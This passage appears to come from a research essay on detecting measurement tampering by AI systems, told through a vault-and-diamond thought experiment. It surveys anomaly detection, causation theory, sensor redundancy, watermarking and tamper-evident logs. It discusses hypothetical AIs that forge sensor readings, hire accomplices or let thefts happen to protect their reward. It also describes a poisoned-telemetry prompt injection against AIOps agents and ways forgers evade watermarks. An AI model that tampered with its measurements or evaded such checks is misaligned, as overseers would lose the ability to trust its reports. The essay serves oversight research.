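Researchers have tested simpler methods that look for unusual activations without needing a formal explanation. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer questions as well as they can when the prompt contains a name from an "Alice-like" group, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contains a "Bob-like" name. The detector has to identify when the model is using the faulty rule.

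Each group had 16 names. The trusted examples used four of the Alice-like names and only the easiest quarter of the questions. The test examples used the other 12 names from each group and the hardest quarter of the questions. The detectors therefore had to accept Alice-like answers to unfamiliar, harder questions and still flag the Bob-like ones. An earlier version of the data used only the names Alice and Bob, which made the task easier on most subjects, probably because a detector could succeed by recognizing the name.

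One typical detector measures how far the model's activations, *h*, are from their average on the trusted set, μ, after allowing for how much they normally vary:

*d*<sup>2</sup> = (*h* − μ)<sup>T</sup> Σ<sup>−1</sup> (*h* − μ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the trusted activations. A large distance counts as an anomaly.

The subjects ranged from arithmetic to the populations of cities. The models were Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, both small by current standards. The table gives the best average AUROC (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) for detectors that used only trusted examples and for those that could also use unlabelled test examples.

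| Detector could learn from | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted examples only | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Trusted and unlabelled test examples | 0.94 | 0.79 |

The detectors' average scores varied widely between subjects. On each of the five arithmetic tasks, detectors averaged between 0.86 and 0.97 for both models. On questions about populations, they averaged 0.91 for Mistral but 0.49 for Llama, even though Llama had learned to answer differently for the two groups of names. On sentiment tasks, they were close to chance for both models. No detector worked well across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such methods might be useful when the stakes are low but need to improve before anyone relies on them when the stakes are high.

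The results most relevant to the vault are from questions where Alice's method and Bob's rule give the same answer, because its owner also has identical readings that may have different origins. On those questions, the best detectors with access to unlabelled test examples scored 0.93 for Mistral and 0.81 for Llama. They did about as well on questions where the answers differed, so they can't have relied only on wrong answers.

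A harmless change in the answers may partly explain why detectors for Mistral averaged only 0.52 on the science questions. By accident, the correct answer was "true" for more than 99 percent of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99 percent of the hard ones. This shift can't be the whole explanation, because the population questions had an equally extreme shift and Mistral's detectors did well on them.

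The experiment has no case that corresponds to a clever defence. Researchers could add one by including a third group of names for which the model answers correctly by a sound method that never appears in the trusted set. If detectors flagged that group as often as the Bob-like group, they would be detecting unfamiliar methods rather than faulty ones.

### The Alignment Research Center's priorities in 2026

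In 2022, ARC devoted about a third of its research to turning explanations into a method of anomaly detection, and another third to defining "explanation". ARC researcher Mike Winer now lists mechanistic anomaly detection as the last of five ingredients in ARC's plan and marks it "optional". He says that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that probably nobody at ARC could spell out how it would work. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic that it is possible.

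ARC now mainly works on estimating a neural network's behaviour from its internal numbers, at least as accurately as running it on random samples would. It has an algorithm that often beats sampling for simple networks with random weights, and has launched a public contest to improve on its methods. It eventually aims to estimate how often a powerful model would cause a catastrophe, and to train the model until that estimate is acceptably low. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives less than even odds that finding explanations will be tractable.

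An estimate of what an investigation would find might help the vault's owner without any definition of the normal reason. Replying to a reader of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano suggested asking for the probability that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated. The owner could ask how likely it is that someone who opened the vault would find the pedestal empty. An accurate answer would reveal a theft by the AI or by a robber, and it would clear an AI that had defended the cameras. This method would fail if the thief could fool the investigators too. Christiano says that dealing with this would require philosophical work on how to refer to the causes of observations instead of the observations themselves.

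Outsiders also cause trouble for ARC's distinction between a model and its surroundings. Winer explains that training has optimized a model's parameters to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, so researchers shouldn't assume that its unseen behaviour resembles what they have seen. Nothing has optimized the natural world this way, so ARC is willing to learn about a model's surroundings from samples. Winer makes an exception for people who deliberately corrupt the data. A robber who attacks the sensors is another exception, because he is part of the AI's surroundings and is trying to fool the owner. Even many samples from quiet nights may reveal little about what he will do.

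## Asking what caused the readings, and who

Courts often use the "but-for" test to decide whether one event caused another. Under this test, the first event is a cause if the second would not have happened without it. The vault's owner could try this by asking what the cameras would have shown if the AI had done nothing.

In Case C, the AI protects the diamond and both cameras. Without its plan, the cameras would have shown the same picture, because the robber would have taken the diamond and forged the footage from both. The picture would also have been the same without the AI's plan in Case B, where the AI itself steals the diamond and forges the footage, because the diamond would still have been there. These cases are the two extreme rows of the earlier eight-subset table. Since the footage doesn't depend on the AI's plan in either case, the test can't distinguish the defender from the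 forger.

The test is no more useful when a robber ignores the cameras. The picture then depends on the AI just as much if the AI stopped him as if it looped the footage to hide the theft.

### Causes with a backup

Philosophers call the difficulty in Case C preemption: one thing causes an event that a backup would otherwise have caused. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's passes through where the bottle stood. Nearly everyone says that Suzy's throw broke the bottle, although it would have broken without her. *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a patient who dies of an accidental morphine overdose while a terminal illness is the backup cause.

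In Case C, the backup is the robber's forgery, which would have put a diamond on the screen if the AI hadn't prevented it.

In 1973, the philosopher David Lewis proposed that one event causes another if a chain of events connects them, each depending on the one before. This definition works for Case C. The diamond is on its pedestal because the AI guarded it, and the cameras show a diamond because it is on its pedestal. To check the second link, we imagine the diamond missing at the moment of filming and leave the past as it was. By then the AI has already kept the robber away from the cameras, so they would show an empty pedestal. Lewis rules out "backtracking", which here would mean reasoning from the missing diamond back to a successful robbery.

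Lewis's chains don't work for the bottle, because Billy's rock would still break it even if Suzy's vanished in mid-air. A robber who would start a loop as soon as the diamond left its pedestal creates the same problem in the vault. *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), another entry in the encyclopedia, revised in 2024, calls preemption the biggest problem for Lewis's theory and says the most popular approach now uses structural equations, which describe how each part of a situation depends on the others.

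### Producing a picture and protecting it

The philosopher Ned Hall describes a different difficulty, double prevention, in *Two Concepts of Causation*. Suzy is now flying a bomber and Billy is her escort. Billy shoots down an enemy pilot who would otherwise have shot her down, and she bombs her target. He has prevented something that would have prevented the bombing. The bombing depends on his shot, but he may have fired it hundreds of miles away, with no physical process connecting it to her plane.

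Hall concludes that "cause" covers two relations: dependence, where the effect would not have happened without the cause, and production, where the cause helps bring about the effect through a connected series of events. Suzy's throw produces the broken bottle, even though the bottle would have broken without it. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, but the shot isn't part of the series of events that produces the bombing.

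An AI that locks out a robber is like Billy in the plane. It only stops someone from interfering, while light from the diamond produces the picture. An AI that loops the footage is itself producing the picture. The owner might therefore ask whether the AI helped produce the readings.

That question gives the right answer for locks and loops but not for every case. An AI could forge a picture by cutting the connection that refreshes the screen, so that the last frame stays there. This is double prevention, because the AI prevents an update that would have removed the old frame. By contrast, an honest AI that switches on the lights helps to produce every picture. Hall also accepts that the answer can depend on the level of detail. Two signals may seem to produce an output together, but a look inside the device may show that one of them only blocks something that would have stopped the output.

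Skow (2023), in *Two Concepts of Double Prevention*, argues that interrupting a preventer that has begun preventing something is causation, but blocking it before it begins is not. If so, an AI that drags a robber away from a camera he is already covering helps cause the picture, but an AI that locks him out beforehand does not. This may be right about causation, but it would be a bad basis for rewards, because it would give the AI a reason to let the robber cover the camera before stopping him.

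In Case C, the AI's defence doesn't produce the picture, and the picture doesn't depend on it. Hall discusses a similar case, in which a second escort would have shot down the enemy if Billy had not. People are still inclined to give Billy some credit. Hall suggests that they hold fixed the fact that the second escort did not fire, which makes the bombing depend on Billy again. He wasn't sure this would work in general. The same step helps in the vault, where the backup is a forger rather than a second defender. If we hold fixed the fact that the robber forged nothing, the picture depends on the AI's defence.

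### Holding the facts fixed

Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, turn this step into a definition of actual causation, the causation of particular events rather than general tendencies. They describe a situation with variables and equations. To ask what would have happened, they set one variable to a new value and leave the other equations alone. They may also set some other variables, even to values those variables never had, as long as this doesn't interfere with the process that actually took place.

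Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplifies the rule by allowing other variables to be held only at their actual values. *X* = *x* is then an actual cause of an event if both occurred and, for some other value *x*′ and some set of variables *W* with actual values *w*,

the event does not occur when *X* = *x*′ and *W* = *w*.

The cause must also have no unnecessary parts. In the bottle example, we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle. The bottle would then survive without Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause. No fact that we could hold fixed would make the bottle's survival depend on Billy's throw in this way.

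We can apply this definition to the AI. In Case C, we hold fixed that nobody forged the picture and remove the AI's defence. The cameras then show an empty pedestal, so the defence caused the good picture. In Case B, we hold fixed that the diamond is gone and remove the AI's plan. The cameras again show an empty pedestal, so the theft and forgery caused the good picture too. The definition handles preemption correctly, but asking whether the AI caused the readings doesn't distinguish defence from forgery, because the answer is yes in both cases.

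### Changing only the diamond

The owner should instead ask whether the diamond caused the readings. The criterion is whether the readings would change if only the diamond's presence changed, while the sensors, the guards and any interference stayed as they actually were. None of these philosophers and computer scientists wrote about forged sensors, so this criterion is a new application of their work, and nobody has tested it on a trained predictor.

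In the earlier formula, a camera's reading is 1 − *t*(1 − *w*), where *t* is 1 if the diamond is gone and *w* is 1 if somebody forged that camera. The criterion holds *w* at its actual value. If *w* is 0, the reading is 1 − *t*, which depends on whether the diamond is there. If *w* is 1, the reading is 1 either way.

The table compares the three questions. In its version of Case E, a robber loops the camera footage before the AI stops him from taking the diamond.

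| Question | Case A: no robber | Case B: AI steals and forges | Case C: AI blocks everything | Case D: robber succeeds, AI idle | Case E: robber forges, AI saves the diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would the picture differ if the AI had done nothing? | No | No | No | No | No |
| Did the AI's actions cause the picture, on Halpern's definition? | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Would the picture change with the diamond alone? | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

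Only the bottom row groups the defender with the quiet night and not with the forgeries. Readings that pass are trustworthy evidence that the diamond is there. If the readings fail, we can't tell from them whether the diamond is safe, though it may be, as in Case E.

A forger who knew about the criterion could rig a camera to show a diamond only when the pedestal was empty. The owner should therefore also require the reading to be good when the diamond is there and bad when it is not.

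The criterion catches some forgeries that the repaired versions of the plausibility test missed. If the AI feeds both cameras' screens from one recorder or leaves a counterfeit on the pedestal, putting the diamond back changes neither picture. The owner can also apply the criterion to each sensor separately. If the AI saves the diamond but fails to protect one of three cameras, the other two still provide good evidence.

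Mechanistic anomaly detection left open whether a guard on a camera causes the reading or is only a condition for it. On Halpern's definition, the guard is not a cause, because without it the robber would have forged the camera's picture, which would still have shown a diamond. The guard makes the picture depend on the diamond. This is a reason to describe a guarded camera simply as a working camera, and under that description the two-sensor refinement passes an honest defender.

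### Why the sensors must stay as they were

Suppose a robber has looped footage of the diamond ready but will play it only if he gets the diamond, and the AI locks him out. If the owner asks what the cameras would have shown with the diamond gone, the natural answer is that the robber must have taken it and played his loop, so the picture would be the same and an honest AI would fail the test.

This case has the same structure as the bottle example. The diamond corresponds to Suzy's rock, and the loop to Billy's, which would have broken the bottle if hers hadn't arrived first. If we hold fixed the fact that no loop was playing, the cameras would show an empty pedestal without the diamond, so we correctly conclude that the diamond caused the readings.

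Case E shows that the choice of variables matters too. If the only variables are the diamond, the loop and the picture, either of the first two is enough for a good picture. Both are then causes under Halpern and Pearl's definition, just as both arsonists are when either one's match would have burned down the forest. If we add a variable for whether light from the diamond reaches the screen, only the loop is a cause, because it cut off that light. Halpern and Pearl make the general point that, in cases of preemption, a model can tell rival causes apart only if it has a variable whose value depends on which of them was at work.

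The choice is harder if the AI fits the pedestal with a tripwire that would start a loop if the diamond left, but the diamond stays. If the owner holds fixed the fact that no loop is playing, the picture passes, which is correct because it did come from the diamond. If the owner treats the tripwire as part of the camera and lets it operate, the picture fails, which is a useful warning about the camera. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, accept that judgments of actual causation are subjective because they depend on such choices. An owner would do well to check both versions.

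The criterion relies on a disputed theory, but uses relatively little of it. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) describes Halpern and Pearl's accounts as by far the most influential, but mentions dozens of attempts to improve on them and compares twelve formal definitions. The criterion holds facts only at their actual values, and Halpern proves that any cause under his stricter definition is also a cause under the two earlier versions.

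Andreas and Guenther (2022) object that counterfactual accounts that can handle preemption give wrong results for switches. Suppose an AI switches the owner's screen from one working camera to another. If we hold fixed the fact that the first camera is off the screen and undo the switch, the screen goes blank. These accounts therefore count the switch as a cause of the good picture, even though the owner would have had one anyway. This is a fair objection to asking whether the AI caused the readings, but it is less of a problem when we ask about the diamond, since both cameras respond to it.

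### Finding the diamond inside the predictor

The criterion is easy to apply to a computer program. Roger and colleagues in effect applied it when choosing which vault programs to leave out of their validation set. In a real vault, the owner has to rely on the predictor.

Halpern and Pearl start from a causal model that is already written down. The predictor may contain a similar model, but only as unlabelled numbers. The owner can't simply add "the diamond is gone" to the predictor's input, because a good predictor would backtrack, inferring that a robber had probably come and looped the cameras, and would therefore forecast a good picture.

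The owner would have to change whatever inside the predictor represents the diamond without affecting whatever represents the robber's loop. The owner would first have to find both representations, and finding the one for the diamond is the original problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

If the owner mistook the part of the predictor that represents a diamond on the screen for the part that represents a diamond in the vault, every forgery would pass, because changing that part would change the forecast picture in every case. The two-sensor refinement doesn't require the owner to identify the diamond, but it does require a definition of "explanation", which nobody has.

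### Who forged the picture?

Cases B and D both fail the criterion, so the owner still has to find out which one occurred. The owner now needs to explain the state of the camera by asking what caused somebody's loop to be playing on it.

Preemption can occur here too. Suppose the AI loops a camera at midnight, and a robber arrives an hour later with an identical loop. The AI caused the forgery, even though the robber would have done the same thing without it. Halpern and Pearl compare this kind of problem to a murder trial in which two people fired. The prosecutor needs evidence that would differ depending on whose shot killed the victim, such as the side on which the bullet entered. The vault's owner needs similar evidence, perhaps a log of who had access to the camera at midnight.

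Causation also separates the two versions of Case D. If the AI could have stopped the robber but did nothing, the forgery depends on its inaction. If it did everything it could and still lost, no other choice would have prevented the forgery.

Counting every omission as a cause would produce too many causes. *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* discusses flowers that die because a gardener fails to water them. The Queen didn't water them either, but most people say that only the gardener's failure caused their death, because watering them was the gardener's job. Guarding the vault is the AI's job, so its failure to act should be treated like the gardener's.

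Roger and colleagues define measurement tampering as something the AI does purposefully, so causing the readings is not enough. Researchers have proposed formal accounts of responsibility, blame and intention that could make "purposefully" more precise.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and blame*, treat responsibility as a matter of degree. An act's degree of responsibility for an outcome is

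1 / (*k* + 1),

where *k* is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on the act. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, the result depends on each supporter's vote, so each has responsibility 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other votes would have to change first, so each has responsibility 1/6. Blame takes account of what the agent believed. It is the average degree of responsibility across the situations the agent thought possible, weighted by how likely the agent thought each one.

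*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on how people explain events, reports that this model predicted people's judgments about members of a group better than a simple counterfactual test did. The review also notes that the model assigns responsibility to events rather than people, although researchers can extend it to groups.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines an agent's intentions by its reasons for choosing as it does, including instrumental goals, which it pursues only as a means to something else. An agent can intend an outcome only if it can influence that outcome and the outcome affects how well it does by its own standards. The definitions are meant for real systems such as language agents, though the paper acknowledges that attributing intentions to AI is contentious.

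### The AI hires the robber

Suppose the AI hires a robber to loop the cameras and lets him keep the diamond as payment. The robber produced the forgery, but he would not have done so without the payment, so the AI's responsibility is 1. The robber's is also 1, since degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1. If the AI hired him because forged footage would raise its score, it intended the forgery as an instrumental goal, even if it had no interest in the diamond. The owner should treat this as Case B.

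The AI could also hire the attacker to attack the sensors and lose. Halpern discusses an assassin who poisons a drink only because a bodyguard has already added the antidote, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. If we hold the poisoning fixed, the antidote saved the drinker's life, so every version of the definition of causation counts it as a cause of survival. That seems wrong, because without the antidote nobody would have added the poison. Halpern thinks we have to settle such cases by judging what is normal.

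In the vault, an accomplice attacks only because the AI is ready to stop him. The diamond is safe and the cameras work, so the footage rightly passes the criterion. Crediting the AI with the rescue is dangerous, though, because an owner who paid a bonus for every foiled robbery would encourage the AI to arrange more of them. Rewarding only the diamond's safety would avoid this.

### The AI leaves the door unlocked

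In this case, the AI knows a robber is outside and leaves the door unlocked. He takes the diamond and loops the camera footage. The AI hasn't touched a camera or communicated with anyone, but a locked door would have stopped the robber.

If the door was the only way in, the AI's responsibility for the forgery is 1. If the owner had also left a window open, the AI's responsibility falls to 1/2 in a model that leaves out how the robber entered, because locking the door would have prevented the forgery only if someone had also closed the window. In a model that includes the fact that he used the door, the AI's responsibility is 1 again, since we can hold fixed that he didn't use the window.

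The AI's degree of blame depends on what it believed. Suppose the door was the only way in. If the AI thought there was a 90 percent chance that a robber was outside and able to complete the theft and the forgery, its degree of blame is 0.9. If it thought the chance was 1 percent, its degree of blame is 0.01.

It is harder to tell whether the AI intended the forgery, because even a merely careless AI could have influenced whether the robber forged the cameras, and the forgery would have affected its reward too. The owner could test for intent by telling the AI that the robber can't forge footage. If the AI then locks the door, it was probably relying on the forgery to protect its reward. If it still leaves the door unlocked, it was more likely careless. The test works only if the AI believes the owner.

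As in the earlier training example, a reward based on readings can encourage this behaviour without the AI ever forging anything.

### The AI repairs a hacked camera

A robber hacks a camera to show an empty pedestal, although the diamond is still there. The AI knows this and overwrites the false picture with a true one. Whether the owner should trust the new picture depends on how the AI made it.

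If the AI relays live video from a second, working camera, the picture changes with the diamond and passes the criterion. But the owner's two screens now show the same camera's view, so their agreement no longer adds evidence.

In Case E, the AI inserts an old photograph of the diamond. The picture happens to be accurate, but it fails the criterion because it would look the same if the diamond had been stolen.

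The AI might instead inspect the pedestal and draw a diamond only if it finds one. The picture then depends on whether the diamond is there, as long as the AI's judgment is also allowed to vary. An owner who accepts such a picture as evidence is using the AI as a sensor, even though the cameras were there so that nobody had to trust the AI's report.

The AI produced the new picture in all three versions, and its responsibility for the good reading is 1 each time, because the screen would otherwise have shown an empty pedestal. These facts don't distinguish a repair from a forgery, but the AI's intention might. To test it, the owner could remove the diamond, make the camera falsely show one, and see whether the AI corrects the camera even though an accurate picture would lower its score. An AI that repairs cameras only when this improves its score is pursuing good readings rather than accurate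 ones.

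## What more sensors and outside checks can settle

Roger and colleagues, who want to oversee AIs with redundant measurements, consider tampering by outsiders "not relevant in most scenarios". That depends on who can access the data, and some AI systems now use records that anyone can write to.

### Strangers who write in the logs

Companies have begun to let AI agents run their computer systems, a practice called AIOps. When something breaks, the agent looks for the cause in the system's telemetry (logs, performance figures and traces of individual requests), then proposes or carries out a repair. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, showed that an outsider with no special access can plant false telemetry and so choose the repair. In *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) classifies this as an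 attack on the integrity of an AI's inputs.

The attack relies on how websites log errors. If somebody requests a page that doesn't exist, the site often copies part of the request into its log. The attacker sends many faulty requests that contain a false diagnosis and a harmful remedy. In one example, the attacker blames the errors on a web server that doesn't support the current encryption standard, and recommends upgrading it from a software source the attacker controls. The errors set off an alarm, which starts the agent, and the agent finds the diagnosis in the log.

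The team tried every combination of three sample applications, two agent designs, two language models and three harmful repairs. It ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for 180 trials. Another language model judged whether the agent's repair matched the attacker's, and the team found no mistakes in the 20 verdicts it checked by hand.

The attack succeeded in 90 percent of trials on average. It worked least often (82 percent) on a hotel booking system, where the attacker could only write into web addresses, which garbled the text. It succeeded 96 percent of the time against GPT-4o and 84 percent against the newer GPT-4.1. Both models are old, and current ones may resist better. When the team replaced the false diagnosis with ordinary prompt injection, text that orders a model to drop its task, the attack never worked. It also never worked against a defence that puts a neutral label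 in place of any text an outsider could have supplied before the agent reads it. However, that defence covers only the routes into the log that a scan has already found.

The applications had no faults until the attacker provoked the errors, so the attack resembles Case F, in which an outsider makes a success look like a failure. It could easily turn into a fake positive. If an operator judged the agent's repair by whether the errors stop, the attacker could stop sending requests and make the harmful repair appear to have worked.

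These were test installations, and one reader of Schneier's post wanted the attack tried on commercial products, which usually clean up telemetry before using it. The study shows that the attack is practical but doesn't show that it is common. Earlier experiments had misled AI systems that defend networks, but Pasquini and colleagues point out that the attackers in those experiments had already broken in. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats telemetry as a channel that an adversary can write to. Roger and colleagues may still be right about most tasks, but not about an AI that guards or repairs something strangers can reach.

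### Five sensors and a limit on forgery

Suppose *k* sensors each report whether the diamond is there, forgers can falsify at most *q* of them, and all the others are right. If the diamond is gone, forgers must have falsified every sensor that shows it. So if more than *q* sensors show the diamond, it is there. Likewise, if more than *q* show an empty pedestal, it is gone.

Full agreement proves the outcome only if *k* > *q*, because otherwise the forgers could have falsified every sensor. A majority vote is always right only if *k* > 2*q*, because the honest sensors, which may number only *k* − *q*, have to outnumber the forged ones. With five sensors, these limits work out as follows.

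| Most sensors that forgers can falsify | Does full agreement prove the outcome? | Is the majority always right? | Results that settle nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | Yes | None |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | None |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | None |
| 3 | Yes | No | Three against two, either way |
| 4 | Yes | No | Any disagreement |
| 5 | No | No | All |

If the owner requires all five sensors to agree, a robber who can tamper with only four can't convince the owner that a stolen diamond is still there. But he can stop an honest AI from showing that the diamond is safe, because forging one sensor to show an empty pedestal leaves the owner unsure.

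The hard part is knowing *q*, which has to count every sensor that anyone could falsify. If the AI could falsify two sensors and a robber could falsify two others, *q* is four, although neither could outvote the honest sensors alone. The owner can't set *q* low on the grounds that the AI guards the cameras, because the owner is partly trying to find out whether it did. The limit has to come from something else, such as keeping the sensors in separate buildings, on separate networks or under separate staff.

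A sensor can also give a false reading when nobody has touched it. *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation* (Fang, Blum and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who picks up a radar's pulse, stores it and sends it back late, so that a radar in perfect working order reports the wrong distance. Similarly, a counterfeit diamond can fool every camera in a vault at once, in which case five cameras are no better than one at detecting it.

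If *k* > *q* and all the sensors show the diamond, the owner can rule out Cases B and D, in which it is gone. The owner still can't distinguish Case C from Case E, because a looped camera and a defended one both show a diamond that is really there. If *k* > 2*q* and the sensors disagree, the owner learns which sensors are false, but not who falsified them.

### Systems that change over time

The factor of two also appears in research on factories, power grids and water networks, where sensors measure different things and the readings change from moment to moment. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, describe such a system by a list of numbers *x*, its state, which evolves by a known rule:

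*x*(*t* + 1) = *Ax*(*t*), *y*(*t*) = *Cx*(*t*) + *e*(*t*).

Here *y* is the list of readings, and *e* is whatever the attacker adds to them, which is zero for every sensor left alone. The owner wants to recover the starting state from *T* rounds of readings. Fawzi and colleagues prove that this is possible despite any attack on *q* sensors exactly when, for every *z* other than zero,

the number of sensors with a nonzero entry in at least one of *Cz*, *CAz*, …, *CA*<sup>*T*−1</sup>*z* is greater than 2*q*.

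The vector *z* is the difference between two possible starting states, so the condition requires any two histories to differ on more than 2*q* sensors. If they differed on only 2*q*, an attacker could make half of those sensors fit one history and half fit the other, and the owner could not tell which history was real. With *p* sensors, the owner can never correct *p*/2 or more forgeries, but for almost all systems can correct any smaller number. With five sensors, the limit is two, as in the table.

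The rule of change lets the owner check sensors against one another even when they measure different things. For example, a gauge in a water tank can be checked against a meter on the outlet pipe, because the level an hour from now depends on the flow until then. This relies on strong assumptions: the owner knows *A* and *C* exactly, the system is linear, and the attacker attacks the same sensors throughout. Finding the smallest set of forged sensors that would explain the readings can also take too long to be practical, so Fawzi and colleagues offer a faster method that works under a stricter condition.

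Detecting that something is wrong requires less redundancy. According to *Sensor Attack Detection Method for Encrypted State Observers* (2025), the owner can do so if they could still reconstruct the state after discarding any *q* sensors. This condition corresponds to *k* > *q*.

Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, assume a much stronger attacker, who knows the whole system and its state at every moment and can alter the process as well as the readings. They find the same factor of two: some attack on *q* components escapes identification exactly when some attack on at most 2*q* components escapes detection. By "identification" they mean finding which components were attacked, so even successful identification would not reveal who the attacker was. In an example close to Case D, they design an attack that steals water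 from a reservoir in a model network and adjusts the readings so that no monitor can detect the theft.

Fang and colleagues' method drops several of these assumptions. It sets no limit on how many sensors the attacker controls, allows the attacker to switch sensors at every step, and needs no formula for the system, only training data that nobody has attacked. One part learns what normal sequences of readings look like and discards sequences that don't fit. An attacker can easily defeat this part alone by substituting a different normal sequence, such as the path of a car that took another road. A further check compares each sensor's reading with a prediction of what an untampered sensor would report about the object's actual path. Against attackers who didn't know about the protection, the method's estimates matched, to two decimal places, those of a system given the identities of the false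 sensors. Extra checks limit the damage from attackers who do know about it.

This should work better for a car than for a diamond. A car's next position follows closely from its last one, so a faked path soon differs from the prediction. A diamond on a pedestal should stay where it is, and a loop of old footage shows the same thing. If the attacker loops every camera, the forgery matches the prediction, and the limit *k* > *q* still applies.

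### A secret signal in the picture

The owner can test the sensors instead of waiting for their readings to conflict. In 2009 the control engineers Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli studied replay attacks, in which an attacker records a system's normal readings and plays them back while doing damage. *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (2020) points out that the attacker needs no detailed knowledge of how the system works. The remedy, now called physical watermarking, adds a small, secret random signal to the system's inputs. Working sensors register the current signal's effects, so readings that show the effects of an earlier signal suggest a replay.

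In the vault, the owner could install a lamp that is bright or dim each second according to a coin toss. A live camera shows tonight's pattern. A loop from yesterday shows yesterday's, which matches in any given second with probability one half. The chance that it matches for 20 seconds is

(1/2)<sup>20</sup>, or about one in a million.

A flickering lamp does little harm to the vault, but random inputs to a chemical plant make it run less well. In *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design*, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019) therefore choose the signal to balance the chance of detecting an attack against the loss of performance.

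Watermarking is a practical test related to the criterion that the picture should change if only the diamond changes. An owner can't make the diamond vanish for a moment to see what the cameras show, but can change the light that falls on it and check that the picture changes too. Cameras that an honest AI has defended pass, because they still record the change in light. A looped camera fails whether or not the diamond is there. Against replayed footage, this check distinguishes Case C from Cases B, D and E, which neither the plausibility test nor extra cameras can do. It doesn't distinguish Case E from the thefts, so after a failed check the owner still has to find out whether the diamond is safe.

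Forgers with better equipment can pass the secret-signal test. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that adding a secret signal to a linear system doesn't change which attacks can escape detection. The effects of the signal and the attack add together, so an attack that leaves no trace without the signal still leaves none when it is added. In the vault, a robber could let the live picture through and paint in only the diamond, brightening it whenever the wall behind it brightens. He can see the lamp, so he doesn't need to know the pattern in advance. He could also put a counterfeit on the pedestal and leave the picture unedited.

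The lamp provides much better evidence that footage was forged than of who forged it. The AI is better placed than a robber to forge footage with the right flicker. If it operates the lamp, it knows the pattern and can build it into the footage. If the owner operates the lamp, the AI may still be able to watch it through another camera. The owner could try to exploit this by giving the pattern only to the AI, so that forged footage with the right flicker would point towards the AI. But someone editing the live footage would produce the same flicker, and an AI that wanted to incriminate a robber could play an old loop with the wrong one.

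### Records that nobody can rewrite

Logs of who used the cameras bear more directly on authorship, as long as nobody can alter them afterwards. A common way to make alterations visible is to chain the entries together with hashes. Each new fingerprint covers the latest entry and the fingerprint before it:

*h*<sub>*n*</sub> = *H*(*h*<sub>*n*−1</sub>, entry *n*).

Changing entry 40 changes *h*<sub>40</sub> and every fingerprint after it. If the owner keeps the latest fingerprint where neither the AI nor an outsider can reach it, the owner can detect any later change to the log. Storing everything is expensive, so *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends keeping identifiers, hashes and labels, with pointers to the full content. But if somebody deletes the vault's footage, the hash proves only that footage is missing, not what it showed.

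A log that nobody can rewrite guarantees only that its entries haven't changed since the system wrote them. Pasquini and colleagues assumed that their attacker couldn't tamper with stored telemetry, but the attack still worked because the system itself wrote the false entries, which such a log would have preserved.

An access log that covers every way of reaching the cameras can separate Case B, where the AI's account issued the command that started the loop, from Case D, where some other account did. It can also separate Case C, where the attempts failed, from Case E, where a loop began, but it doesn't record whether the diamond is still there.

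But a log entry under an account doesn't prove who was using the account, since a robber may have stolen the AI's password, or the AI may have stolen a technician's. Pasqualetti and colleagues add that credentials offer no protection against insiders. They cite the 2000 attack on the sewage system of Maroochy Shire, Australia, in which somebody took over the controllers and released a million litres of sewage. Some tampering, such as holding a picture in front of the lens, leaves no log entry.

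In the AIOps attack, the access log would accurately show the agent's account installing the malicious software, but the outsider's contribution would be among thousands of error messages. An owner who went by the account name would wrongly blame the AI. To find the outsider, the owner would have to ask why the agent chose that repair and trace its diagnosis back to a request from the public website.

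### A sensor nobody can reach

Suppose the owner has one sensor that nobody can reach, such as a scale sealed into the pedestal with its own battery and its own line to the owner, and suppose no counterfeit can fool it. Forgers can then never falsify every sensor, and the owner doesn't need to count how many they can falsify, because this one reading is enough. If it shows the diamond, the case is A, C, E or F, and the AI has earned its reward. If it shows no diamond while the cameras show one, the case is B or D.

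A secure sensor can also expose attacks on other sensors. *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (2026) uses a set of sensors known to be secure to work out which of the others are under attack. In the vault, this works when the diamond is gone, because any camera that still shows it must be giving a false image. When the diamond is safe, looped and live footage both agree with the scale, so the owner needs the lamp to tell them apart.

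| Check | What it separates | What it assumes about forgers | Does it show who did it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full agreement of *k* sensors | Rules out B and D, but not E | Together they can falsify fewer than *k* | No |
| Secret signal | C from B, D and E | They replay old footage and can't add the signal | No, at best a clue |
| Log that nobody can rewrite | B from D, and C from E | They can't avoid the log or use another's account | Yes, if the assumption holds |
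| Sensor nobody can reach | C and E from B and D | They can neither alter it nor fool it | No |

Few owners will have a sensor like that for every task, so occasional inspections may be more realistic. If the AI can't predict which nights the owner will open the vault, a few inspections can correct the reward for every night.

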